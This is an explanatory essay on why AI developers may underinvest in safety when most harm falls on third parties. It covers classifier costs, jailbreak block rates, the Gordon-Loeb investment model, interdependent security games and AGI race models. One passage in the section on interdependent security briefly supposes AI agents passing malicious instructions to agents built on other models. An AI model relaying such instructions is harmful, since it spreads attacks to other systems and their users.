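# How firms decide safety spending when most of the loss falls on others

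## What safety spending buys and who bears the loss

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a company uses to keep its products from doing harm. For developers of artificial intelligence (AI), it pays for filters that block dangerous requests, tests before a model's release, and limits on who may use the most capable systems. The company pays for these measures in full, but much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people who never bought anything from it. Standard economic theory predicts that a company in this position will spend too little on safety.

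Anthropic's filter against biological weapons is an example. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier on several of its Claude models. The classifier is a separate AI system that detects and blocks output that would help someone make such a weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it accounts for close to 5% of inference costs (the cost of the computing used to answer users) for some models and cuts into the company's margins. A customer who uses Claude to write software gets nothing for that money. The classifier protects the potential victims of an attack, who in Amodei's estimate could number in the millions. Amodei calls this a "classic negative externalities problem", meaning that one party's activity imposes costs on others. He fears that rivals will save money by removing their own classifiers, since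 nothing required them to keep any. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

In Anthropic's evaluation, an early version of such filters added 23.7% to the compute used for inference, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that gathers the published figures. It also cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic has since put the overhead at roughly 1% of compute for one model. Filters also occasionally turn away legitimate users. The early version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and over a month on a later model the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The firm bears the costs of both the extra compute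 and the mistaken refusals, though the numbers are small.

A safety filter reduces risk only in the traffic it screens. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on the company's own disclosure, describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms through which roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging across some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk and traced all but 62 to its own teams or to deliberate testing. The lapse does not seem to have been an attempt to save money. Still, the public bore the extra risk for eleven months, and Anthropic's accounts would not have shown it.

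### Private, external and social loss

A *control*, or safeguard, is a measure that lowers the chance or size of a loss, such as a misuse filter, an access limit or a pre-release test. *Private loss* is the part of a loss that the firm bears, including fines, damages paid and lost sales. *External loss* is the part that falls on people or other firms and that the firm does not have to pay for. *Social loss* is the sum of the two. If a stranger suffers €1 million of harm and a court makes the developer pay €200,000 of it, the private loss is €200,000, the external loss is €800,000 and the social loss is still €1 million.

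The right amount of safety spending minimizes the sum of social loss and the cost of prevention. It does not bring losses to zero, because some prevention costs more than the harm it averts. *Underinvestment* is the gap between the right amount and what the firm spends.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats the problem as a market failure (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It argues that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use software to make intimate images of someone without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the developer's production costs. Competition further weakens the incentive, because a firm that delays a release for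 more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The report says only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in safety, and it bases this claim on reasoning about incentives, without figures for what companies spend.

### What a finance department would count

A company that wants to know whether a control is worth buying can use a standard calculation from cybersecurity. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the European Union's network security agency, begins with the single loss expectancy, the amount the organisation expects to lose each time an incident happens. Multiplying it by the number of incidents expected in a year gives the annual loss expectancy, or ALE. The return on security investment (ROSI) is then the expected loss avoided, minus the cost of the control, divided by that cost. In the notation of the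 FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction*:

ROSI = (ALE × M − C) / C

Here M is the share of the loss that the control prevents and C is its cost. ENISA's example is a firm with five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an annual loss expectancy of €75,000. Antivirus software that blocks 80% of the attacks saves €60,000 and costs €25,000. The return is (60,000 − 25,000) / 25,000, or 140%, so the firm should buy the software.

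That firm bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that four fifths of the same €75,000 fell on strangers who could never recover it. The firm's own expected loss drops to €15,000, the software saves it €12,000, and the return becomes (12,000 − 25,000) / 25,000, or minus 52%. The software works exactly as well as before and still leaves society €35,000 a year better off, yet a firm that followed the formula would turn it down. In general, a firm that bears a fraction *s* of the loss will buy a control only if each euro spent prevents more than 1/*s* euros of social loss. At one fifth, that means five euros. (ROSI judges one control at a time; the Gordon-Loeb model, a well-known account of how much a firm should spend on security altogether, starts from the same kind of expected loss.)

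Annualised loss expectancy (ALE) can include losses to others, but whoever fills in the figures decides which losses to count. ENISA advises organisations to count direct losses, such as website downtime and replacement hardware, and indirect ones, such as investigation time and damage to reputation. All of these are losses to the organisation itself. One organisation might put a stolen laptop at €2,000, while another might put it at €100,000 because sensitive information and contracts are at stake.

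The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a passage that ENISA reprints, imagines someone in charge of terrorism mitigation at a chlorine plant who must estimate what a large and deadly explosion would cost "your company, in money and reputation". The neighbours' deaths enter that estimate only through lawsuits and bad press. Schneier's own point was that guesses about the cost and odds of rare disasters are loose enough to justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. Both problems apply to AI, where the worst losses would be rare, very large and borne mostly by outsiders.

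An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures of AI agents to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers. Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed in October 2026, describes similar risks at great length. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible losses to Anthropic, without counting the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to tell investors what they could lose, so this omission reveals little about how Anthropic's managers decide. However, a finance department that calculates return on security investment (ROSI) in the usual way also counts only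 the firm's own losses.

### Customers and third parties

A firm is more likely to lose revenue when its product harms customers than when it harms third parties, who neither bought the product nor chose to use it. A business that finds a model unsafe can switch suppliers or offer a higher price for a safer version, and either decision affects the developer's revenue. Harm to customers therefore tends to become a private loss for the developer even without a lawsuit. Third parties are not buying anything from the developer, so they cannot take their business elsewhere or offer to pay more for safety.

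Bad advice, such as a wrong answer about medication, harms the firm's own customer, but the customer has to notice the error before leaving over it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A buyer who compared test scores would have missed the difference and might have preferred the friendlier model.

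A bug shipped to a business client comes closest to a purely private loss. The client has a contract, often has engineers who can find the fault, and pays enough for the developer to want to keep the account. Such a client is often a *deployer*, a company that builds a developer's model into a product or uses it in its own business. If the bug injures the deployer's customers or bystanders, part of the loss falls outside the developer's contract, and whether the developer ever bears that part depends on what those people can recover and from whom.

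With a fake intimate image, the customer and the victim are different people. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained image tools that let users undress people in photographs. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that users made millions of sexualised images without consent, mainly of women and girls. Three teenagers in Tennessee say in a lawsuit that abusers worked from one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs. She had no subscription, so she could not put pressure on the company by cancelling one.

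Leaving out safeguards may even have attracted customers. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection statutes in November 2026, almost a year after the tools at issue appeared. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to bring Grok to tens of millions of new users. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. No court has settled the matter. If the allegation is right, customers' freedom to choose among suppliers hurt the victims, because some customers wanted the harmful product.

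Losses from a cyberattack or a pathogen made with a model's help are the least likely to appear in the developer's accounts. The attacker may be a paying customer, but the victims could be anyone, and they may never learn which model helped. Amodei writes that large AI-led cyberattacks have already happened and that biology worries him more because a biological attack could kill on a much larger scale. Anthropic warns investors about both kinds of misuse (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even if such an event wiped out the company's entire value, that loss could still be small compared with the victims' losses.

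### How an outside loss can become a private one

To *internalise* an external loss is to make the firm bear it, so that it enters the firm's own calculation. Governments and courts have several ways to bring this about:

- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused, which turns the victim's loss into the firm's bill; under strict liability the firm pays however careful it was, and under negligence only if it was careless.
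- Insurance replaces an uncertain future bill with a premium that the firm pays now, and an insurer that sets premiums by risk gives the firm a reason to become safer.
- A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the external loss that an activity can be expected to cause, payable whether or not the harm occurs.
- Regulation can require a control outright and attach a fine to leaving it out, so that neglect becomes a private cost.

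Each of these works only to the extent that the firm pays the charge. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to trace an AI harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. The damages may also be more than a firm can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a sum no AI company could pay. A firm that cannot pay the full damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. Liability beyond the value of its assets does not deter it, and victims bear the rest of the loss.

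Insurance raises the limit on how much loss a firm can cover, but does not remove it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance can also lead firms to take fewer precautions because someone else will pay for the loss, an effect called *moral hazard*.

### Two questions about real firms

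The analysis so far assumes that a firm judges safeguards by their private return, but AI companies may not reason this way. Amodei says that Anthropic keeps its bioweapon classifiers, which reduce its margins, because it feels that doing so is right. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct". Several developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply when they find them. Such statements may describe real constraints on spending, or spending that the companies would have chosen anyway for the sake of their reputations and customers.

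A firm that bears only part of the loss does not necessarily spend less on preventing harm to others, even if it cares only about its own losses. A control bought to protect paying clients may also protect strangers, and it can be worth its price to a firm that bears well under the full loss. In ENISA's antivirus example, the purchase pays for itself only if the firm bears at least about 42% of the damage, so a firm that follows the formula buys nothing below that share.

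## How much one firm should spend, with and without outside losses

Gordon and Loeb (2002) set out the standard model of a firm's whole security budget in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They built it for a company protecting a body of information, such as a customer list, but remark that it could apply to other assets. For an AI developer, the "breach" might be a request for dangerous help that gets past the filters.

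### The breach function and the firm's choice

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm loses an amount λ if a breach happens. Someone attempts a breach with probability t, and if the firm spends nothing extra, the attempt succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cannot influence t, so they multiply t by λ and call the result the potential loss, L. Before any new spending, the firm's expected loss is vL.

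The firm then chooses how much to spend, z. The breach function, S(z, v), is the probability that an attempt succeeds once the firm has spent that amount. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- If a system is perfectly safe to begin with, it stays safe at any level of spending: S(z, 0) = 0.
- If the firm spends nothing, the vulnerability stays where it was: S(0, v) = v.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

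Spending here means spending on top of the protection a firm already has, so a firm with z = 0 may still have filters and security staff.

The firm's net gain is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)] L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Writing S_z for the change in breach probability per extra dollar, and z* for the best amount, the condition is:

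−S_z(z*, v) L = 1

Getting an actual budget out of this condition requires a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb try two. The simpler is a power function, S = v / (αz + 1)^β, in which α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Solving the condition for z gives:

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If v is 0.64, α is 0.00001, β is 1 and the potential loss is $400,000, the expected loss is $256,000. The product αβvL is 2.56 and its square root is 1.6, so the firm should spend (1.6 − 1) / 0.00001, or $60,000. That lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 64% to 40%. Each additional dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than $1.

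Their other formula, S = v^(αz+1), is exponential and makes very vulnerable systems expensive to protect. With the same α and the same potential loss, the firm spends nothing when v is below roughly 0.1, because the system is already fairly safe, or above roughly 0.7, because the money would hardly help. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of a business unit. So many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

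Anthropic's filters stopped most jailbreaks with a moderate amount of extra computing, so a highly vulnerable system was well worth protecting if the harm was large enough. This is evidence against the same argument when an AI developer might use it to give up on a model that almost anyone can jailbreak, but one case doesn't show which formula fits AI safeguards in general.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

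Under both formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. With the power function and β equal to 1, the best amount is at most 25% of the expected loss, and the $60,000 in the example is 23%.

The rule has since become budgeting advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to companies that let AI agents act on their behalf, but treats the rule's ceiling as firmer than it is. It advises keeping the combined budget for human review, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agents did within about a third of the expected harm, and describes a company that spends more as "over-insuring".

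Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the ceiling held for every breach function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found one for which it fails. In Willemson's formula, S = v(1 − z/b)^k, the risk falls to zero once the firm has spent b. The original assumptions require that the risk never quite reach zero, and Willemson describes how to adjust the end of the curve to meet them. The best budget can reach 44% of the expected loss when k is 3, and it approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Dropping the requirement that the curve be smooth allows k to fall towards 1, and the share then approaches 100%. With k close to 1, each dollar up to b removes almost as much risk as the one before, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

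The 37% ceiling does hold under a stricter assumption. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Gordon and Loeb had required only that each extra dollar remove a smaller amount of risk. Willemson's formula meets their requirement but is not log-convex, because the last dollars remove all the remaining risk. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov found Lelarge's result independently, and both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas are log-convex.

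To prove this, let R be the expected loss that remains after the firm has spent the best amount, and let y be that spending divided by R. One more dollar would then remove one dollar of expected loss, or a fraction 1/R of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss must have been at least R·e^y. Since the firm spent y·R, its spending is at most y·e^(−y) of the original expected loss, and y·e^(−y) is at most 1/e. It equals 1/e only when y is 1, which means the firm's spending equals R.

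Lelarge expects log-convexity because the failure rates of independent safeguards multiply. If one filter lets through a fifth of attacks and a second, independent filter lets through a fifth of those, only one attack in 25 gets past both. If a firm buys the most effective protection per dollar first, each further dollar then removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. The rule still holds when filters overlap, since the later ones add even less. Safeguards that work only in combination could break it. For example, filtering a model on one platform achieves little while the same model runs unfiltered on another, so filtering the last platform may remove more risk than all the earlier work.

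Start-up costs are another exception, which Gordon and Loeb point out. They assume the firm already has some security in place and can add to it a dollar at a time. A developer with no classifier has to build one before it can block anything. In the worked example, spending $60,000 cuts the firm's expected loss by $96,000, a net gain of $36,000. If the firm also had to pay a start-up cost above $36,000, it would do better to spend nothing.

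### Counting what outsiders lose

So far L has included only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to external loss. The formula is the same, but the firm counts only its private loss, while the social optimum counts private and external loss together. The ceiling on the social optimum is therefore 37% of the expected social loss, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, explains. Once external loss is more than about 1.72 times private loss, that ceiling is higher than the firm's whole expected loss. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reports that, according to two separate studies, external losses of this size are likely in practice.

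The 2015 paper uses the numbers from the example above and adds a potential loss to outsiders of $400,000, equal to the firm's own. This raises the social optimum to $126,274. The firm still spends $60,000, 52% less than the social optimum, because it doesn't bear the outside losses. A manager who applied the 37% rule to private loss alone would cap the budget at about $94,000, which is also below the social optimum.

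The table extends the example to losses that fall mostly on outsiders. The spending figures in the 50% row come from the 2015 paper, and the rest are new calculations using the same formula. The last column shows how much the firm's choice raises the total of expected social loss and spending above its minimum.

| External share of social loss | Potential social loss | Firm spends | Social optimum | Underinvestment | Cost to society of the shortfall |
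|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% | $0 |
| 50% | $800,000 | $60,000 | $126,274 | 52% | $27,000 |
| 90% | $4 million | $60,000 | $406,000 | 85% | $748,000 |
| 99% | $40 million | $60,000 | $1.5 million | 96% | $13 million |

The underinvestment percentage is a poor measure of the damage. When outsiders bear half the loss, the firm spends less than half of what it should, yet the total cost to society is only about 8% above the minimum, because the first $60,000 buys most of the cheap protection and protects outsiders as well as the firm. When outsiders bear 99% of the loss, the total is about five times the minimum. The firm leaves the chance of a successful attack at 40%, while spending at the social optimum would reduce it to 4%. A faulty product sold to a business client probably belongs near the top of the table, while a pathogen made with a model's help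 belongs at the bottom or beyond it.

The table holds the firm's own potential loss at $400,000. If that loss were below $156,250 in this example, the firm would spend nothing, because the first dollar of protection would save it less than a dollar and each later dollar would save even less. If the social loss is $800,000, a firm that bears less than about 20% of it spends nothing, although the right amount is still $126,274. With a social loss of $40 million, the firm can bear $150,000 of it and still have no financial reason to spend anything.

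*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds the same kind of threshold in a model of companies that deploy AI systems. A firm buys no AI-specific defence unless the system's capability multiplied by the loss from a breach exceeds 1. Above that threshold, its spending per unit of AI deployed is one less than the square root of that product. If the product is 4 when all losses are counted, the firm should spend one unit on defence for every unit of AI. If the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, the product falls to 1 and it spends nothing.

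Start-up costs make it more likely that a firm spends nothing on safety. In the worked example, when outsiders stand to lose as much as the firm, the socially best budget yields a net gain of about $159,000, while the firm's own net gain from spending $60,000 is $36,000. If the safeguard also had a start-up cost between $36,000 and $159,000, it would still benefit society, but the firm would skip it. This could matter for AI, where a developer may have to train a classifier or hire a specialist testing team before it gets any protection.

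### Which safeguards the firm buys

The model can also help a firm divide its budget according to how much loss each additional dollar prevents, rather than how large the expected loss was to begin with. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an imaginary maker of household appliances that has sorted its data by value and by the chance of a breach, and spends in steps of $1 million. The company spends $4 million on data worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on data of equal value with an 80% chance. The second set starts with four times the expected loss, but the example assumes that the first few million dollars remove nearly all of its risk, so spending more on it would prevent little further loss.

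The appliance maker's losses include repairs, lost revenue, and successful lawsuits. They exclude harm to outsiders who never sue, and adding that harm can change which safeguard looks best.

Imagine two controls that each cost $1 million. Control A prevents $3 million of private loss and no external loss. It might be a system that keeps a paid service running and protects clients' data. Control B prevents $0.5 million of private loss and $20 million of external loss. It might be a filter that blocks weapons requests. For the firm, A has a return on security investment of 200% and B has a return of minus 50%. If we count everyone's losses, A still returns 200%, but B returns 1,950%. The firm would buy A and reject B, although B prevents nearly seven times as much total loss for the same money.

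A bigger budget would not correct this. With $2 million to spend, the firm would still buy only A, since B would lose it $500,000. An outsider who saw the firm's total safety spending rise could not tell from that alone whether it had bought any protection for third parties.

The ranking changes only because the firm receives a different share of the benefit from each of the two controls. If its share were the same for every control, it would rank them all correctly but stop buying too soon. A developer receives very different shares of the benefit from preventing client outages, leaks of its own trade secrets and attacks on strangers, so it can spend generously on some safeguards and neglect others.

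Fairly little liability is enough to change the firm's decision about B. The control pays for itself once the firm has to bear 2.5% ($0.5 million) of the external loss that B prevents, and at 12.5% it becomes as attractive as A. A legal rule could therefore have a large effect on the choice of safeguards while leaving most of the harm with the victims. This assumes that the firm expects to pay and that its managers calculate returns, which they seldom do.

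### How far the assumptions can be trusted

A real firm has to guess the formula and parameters that are given in the sums above, so its results will be less precise than those sums look. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or the vulnerability. Willemson sees no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes any real case. According to Krutilla and colleagues, a later review concluded that the shape of the breach function is an empirical question, and that several candidate functions would allow spending above 37%.

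The parameters matter as much as the shape. Suppose that any given level of protection in the worked example costs twice as much, so that α is 0.000005. The firm then cuts its spending from $60,000 to about $26,000. But if 90% of the loss is external, the social optimum rises from $406,000 to about $516,000, because so much harm is still worth preventing at the higher cost. Underinvestment grows from 85% to 95%. A firm that doubts a safeguard's effectiveness may therefore drop it just when society would want more of it. A company also needs records to estimate these quantities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a company cannot know what its controls are worth if it cannot reconstruct what its agents did.

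The original model also covers a single period, as if the firm had to buy all its protection again each year. Krutilla and colleagues treat protection as an asset that wears out gradually. The firm adds protection until the yearly savings from another dollar of it just cover interest and depreciation on that dollar. They assume that interest and depreciation total between 13% and 53% a year. In their main example, the best level of protection then prevents between 59% and 84% of the expected loss, compared with 37% in the one-period model. The yearly cost is similar in both models, but in theirs the same money maintains a much larger stock of protection.

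In this version, a firm can underinvest because it discounts the future heavily, regardless of who suffers the harm. Krutilla and colleagues assume that organisations discount at anywhere from 3% to 20% a year, while US government guidance uses 3% and 7% to judge regulations. If protection loses 10% of its value a year, a firm that discounts at 20% should hold only about 60% as much of it as a firm that discounts at 3%. A developer racing to release its next model may well be nearer the 20% end. Its filters may also lose value quickly as users find new ways around them.

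Attacks also arrive unevenly over time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that each make further attacks more likely for a while, as might happen after someone publishes a new weakness. The firm can raise its spending during a burst. In simulations, a firm facing about 61 attacks a year, with an average loss of $10,000 per breach, gained up to 15% in net benefit by adjusting its spending instead of holding it at the best constant rate. The gain was largest for firms that began with little protection and fell to 2.6% for a well-protected one.

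They conclude that clustering calls for more investment, but their main comparison overstates its effect. To make attacks less clustered, they let the extra danger after each attack fade faster, which also cuts the expected number of attacks from about 61 a year to about 33. Much of the difference in spending may therefore reflect fewer attacks rather than less clustering. Their fairer test compares the flexible plan with one that ignores clustering but has the right average number of attacks. For a firm starting with no protection, the flexible plan is better by only 0.04% to 0.6%. Against a plan that underestimates the average, the advantage is 7.6% to 11.4%. For a developer expecting waves of misuse, estimating the yearly total correctly matters more than modelling the waves, at least while each loss is modest.

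Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for catastrophic losses, because they consider its assumption of a risk-neutral firm unrealistic in those cases. Such a firm regards a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad. The version with clustered attacks has the same limitation, because its answer also depends only on the average loss. A risk-averse firm would spend more, which could bring its spending closer to the social optimum for accidents that threaten its survival. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so fear of ruin gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that kills a million people than one that kills a thousand, if either would bankrupt it.

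The odds of such a disaster are also unknown. Under the power function with β equal to 1, large budgets grow roughly with the square root of the expected loss. Two experts who agree on everything except the chance of a catastrophe, and differ a hundredfold on that, would therefore recommend budgets that differ about tenfold. We can't use the model to decide which estimate is right, but under either one, a firm that counts only its private loss will spend too little, as long as extra spending reduces the risk.

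That conclusion concerns a firm with no rivals, suppliers or customers who react to what it does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives a result for AI supply chains similar to Gordon and Loeb's, and notes that the Gordon-Loeb model does not connect the best level of spending to market conditions.

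## What changes when several firms interact

When a firm and its rivals, suppliers and customers react to one another, the firm's best safety budget depends on how much the others spend on safety. Its own safeguards can become less useful if a rival is careless, or unnecessary if a rival is careful. They can also stop being worthwhile if they would delay the firm by a few months and let a fast rival overtake it.

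### Protection that depends on a rival's

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it had started in Malta on another airline, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. Pan Am could have screened every bag its own passengers checked in and still lost the aircraft. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem.

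Two identical firms each decide whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected firm has a probability p of an attack through its own entrance, which would cost it L. It also has a probability q of passing an attack on to the other firm. Protection stops attacks through a firm's own entrance, but not those that arrive from the other firm. A firm can suffer the loss only once. With L at 1,000, p at 10%, q at 20% and c at 95, the expected costs are:

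| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects | A: 95, B: 95 | A: 295, B: 100 |
| Firm A does not | A: 100, B: 295 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B protects itself, A can pay 95 for protection or accept an expected loss of 100, so it buys protection. If B does not, A would pay 95 and still expect to lose 200 to attacks that come through B, for a total of 295. Without protection, A expects to lose 280: 100 from direct attacks and 180 from attacks through B. The second figure is 180 rather than 200 because an attack through B adds to A's losses only in the 90% of cases where A has not already suffered the loss. A therefore does not buy protection, because B's lack of it has reduced the value of A's own from 100 to 80.

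The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms protect and one in which neither does. In each, neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. Both equilibria exist whenever pL(1 − q) < c < pL, which here means a price of protection between 80 and 100. Below 80, each firm buys protection regardless of what the other does, and above 100 neither buys it. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will end up in, though their combined cost is 190 if both protect and 560 if neither does.

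Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. At a price of 95, a firm that trusts its rival to protect wants to protect too, so a credible promise may be enough to get both to protect. At a price of 150, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. They would save a combined 260 if both protected, but each does better by not protecting.

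If the firms' costs differ, one firm's decision to protect itself can lead the other to do the same. A firm that can protect itself for 70 will do so whatever its rival does, and the rival, whose protection costs 95, will then follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when this spreads through a group of firms that differ. Where it does, a regulator may need to persuade only a few of them.

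The number of firms matters little in the airline case, because a dangerous bag transfers to only one other airline. With ten airlines, protection is worth about 82 to an airline whose rivals are all unprotected, slightly more than with two. But a computer virus can reach every machine on a network. If each of nine unprotected firms had a separate 20% chance of infecting the tenth, the tenth firm's protection would be worth only about 13. AI developers might face a situation similar to the virus case if they share a data contractor, or if AI agents built on one company's model can pass malicious instructions to agents built on another's.

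In these sums, the firms bear the whole loss. If outsiders bore half of it, protection would be worth at most 50 to each firm, and neither would pay 95 for it, however much it trusted the other. Both would still gain from a binding agreement, because each would pay 95 instead of losing an expected 140. If the agreement were voluntary, each would have a reason to break it. If outsiders bore four fifths of the loss, even a binding agreement would cost the firms more than it saved them.

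### Free riding

With vaccination, the effect is the opposite, because other people's protection replaces one's own. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if a disease spreads only from person to person and everyone else is vaccinated, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine.

In the economist Hal Varian's analysis of free riding, when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest rely on it. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a firm with $400,000 at stake spends $60,000. If that money protected ten such firms equally, as a published method for blocking jailbreaks might, together they should spend about $406,000. But once the total reaches $60,000, no firm gains by adding another dollar.

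Varian also considered systems that are only as safe as their weakest part. Filters against weapons requests may work like this, because users can try another developer if one turns them away. If determined users always find the most permissive model, the developer that cares least about safety sets the level of protection for everyone. A careful developer's filter then spares that developer bad publicity but does little to protect potential victims.

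### Deployers and their model provider

Firms can also free ride along a supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, Nikita Tsoy models one provider of a language model and several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

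1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

The deployers bear the cost of accidents, in the form of fines and lost reputation. The provider bears none of it directly. It gains from safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer model. A deployer's cost per unit sold is:

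a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the deployer's safety investment and n is the provider's. The accident costs that more safety training could remove are b, all other costs are a, and β measures how quickly training removes them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general training data suits each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. (The accident term has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's power function.)

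Competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole. If the products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, the formulas imply that with two deployers, each aims for a safety level about 15% above the industry's joint optimum, and with ten, each aims for twice that optimum.

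But more competitors do not necessarily make any one product safer. Each firm sells less as more firms enter the market, so each has less to gain from cutting its costs. With the same numbers, a deployer with nine rivals aims for a safety level about a third lower than a deployer with one. Even deployers that exceed the joint optimum may still spend too little for everyone else's good, because industry profit excludes harm that the firms are not charged for.

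The provider may invest too little in safety even to maximise the industry's joint profit, because it negotiates its fees after spending the money and the deployers keep part of the benefit. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider captures half of what its safety work is worth to them. If ρ is also one half, it invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit, as long as the deployers still do some safety work themselves. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but each negotiates alone.

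A deployer also does less safety work as the provider does more. As long as the deployers still do some, extra work by the provider replaces theirs and the finished product is no safer. In that case, the provider's underinvestment wastes money, because every deployer pays separately for work the provider could have done once. The underinvestment makes the products less safe only if the provider should have gone beyond the level of safety the deployers aim for.

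In this model, shifting existing liability from the deployers to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover the liability. New liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest in safety.

Tsoy analyzes only frequent, minor failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which more safety training predictably makes rarer. The analysis does not cover catastrophes. It also depends on the deployer bearing some loss from accidents, so competition gives a deployer no reason to prevent harm to strangers who never sue.

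### Racing for a prize

In a race to build the most capable AI, a catastrophe could hurt a careful developer as badly as a careless one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem in 2016. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they showed how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

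Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

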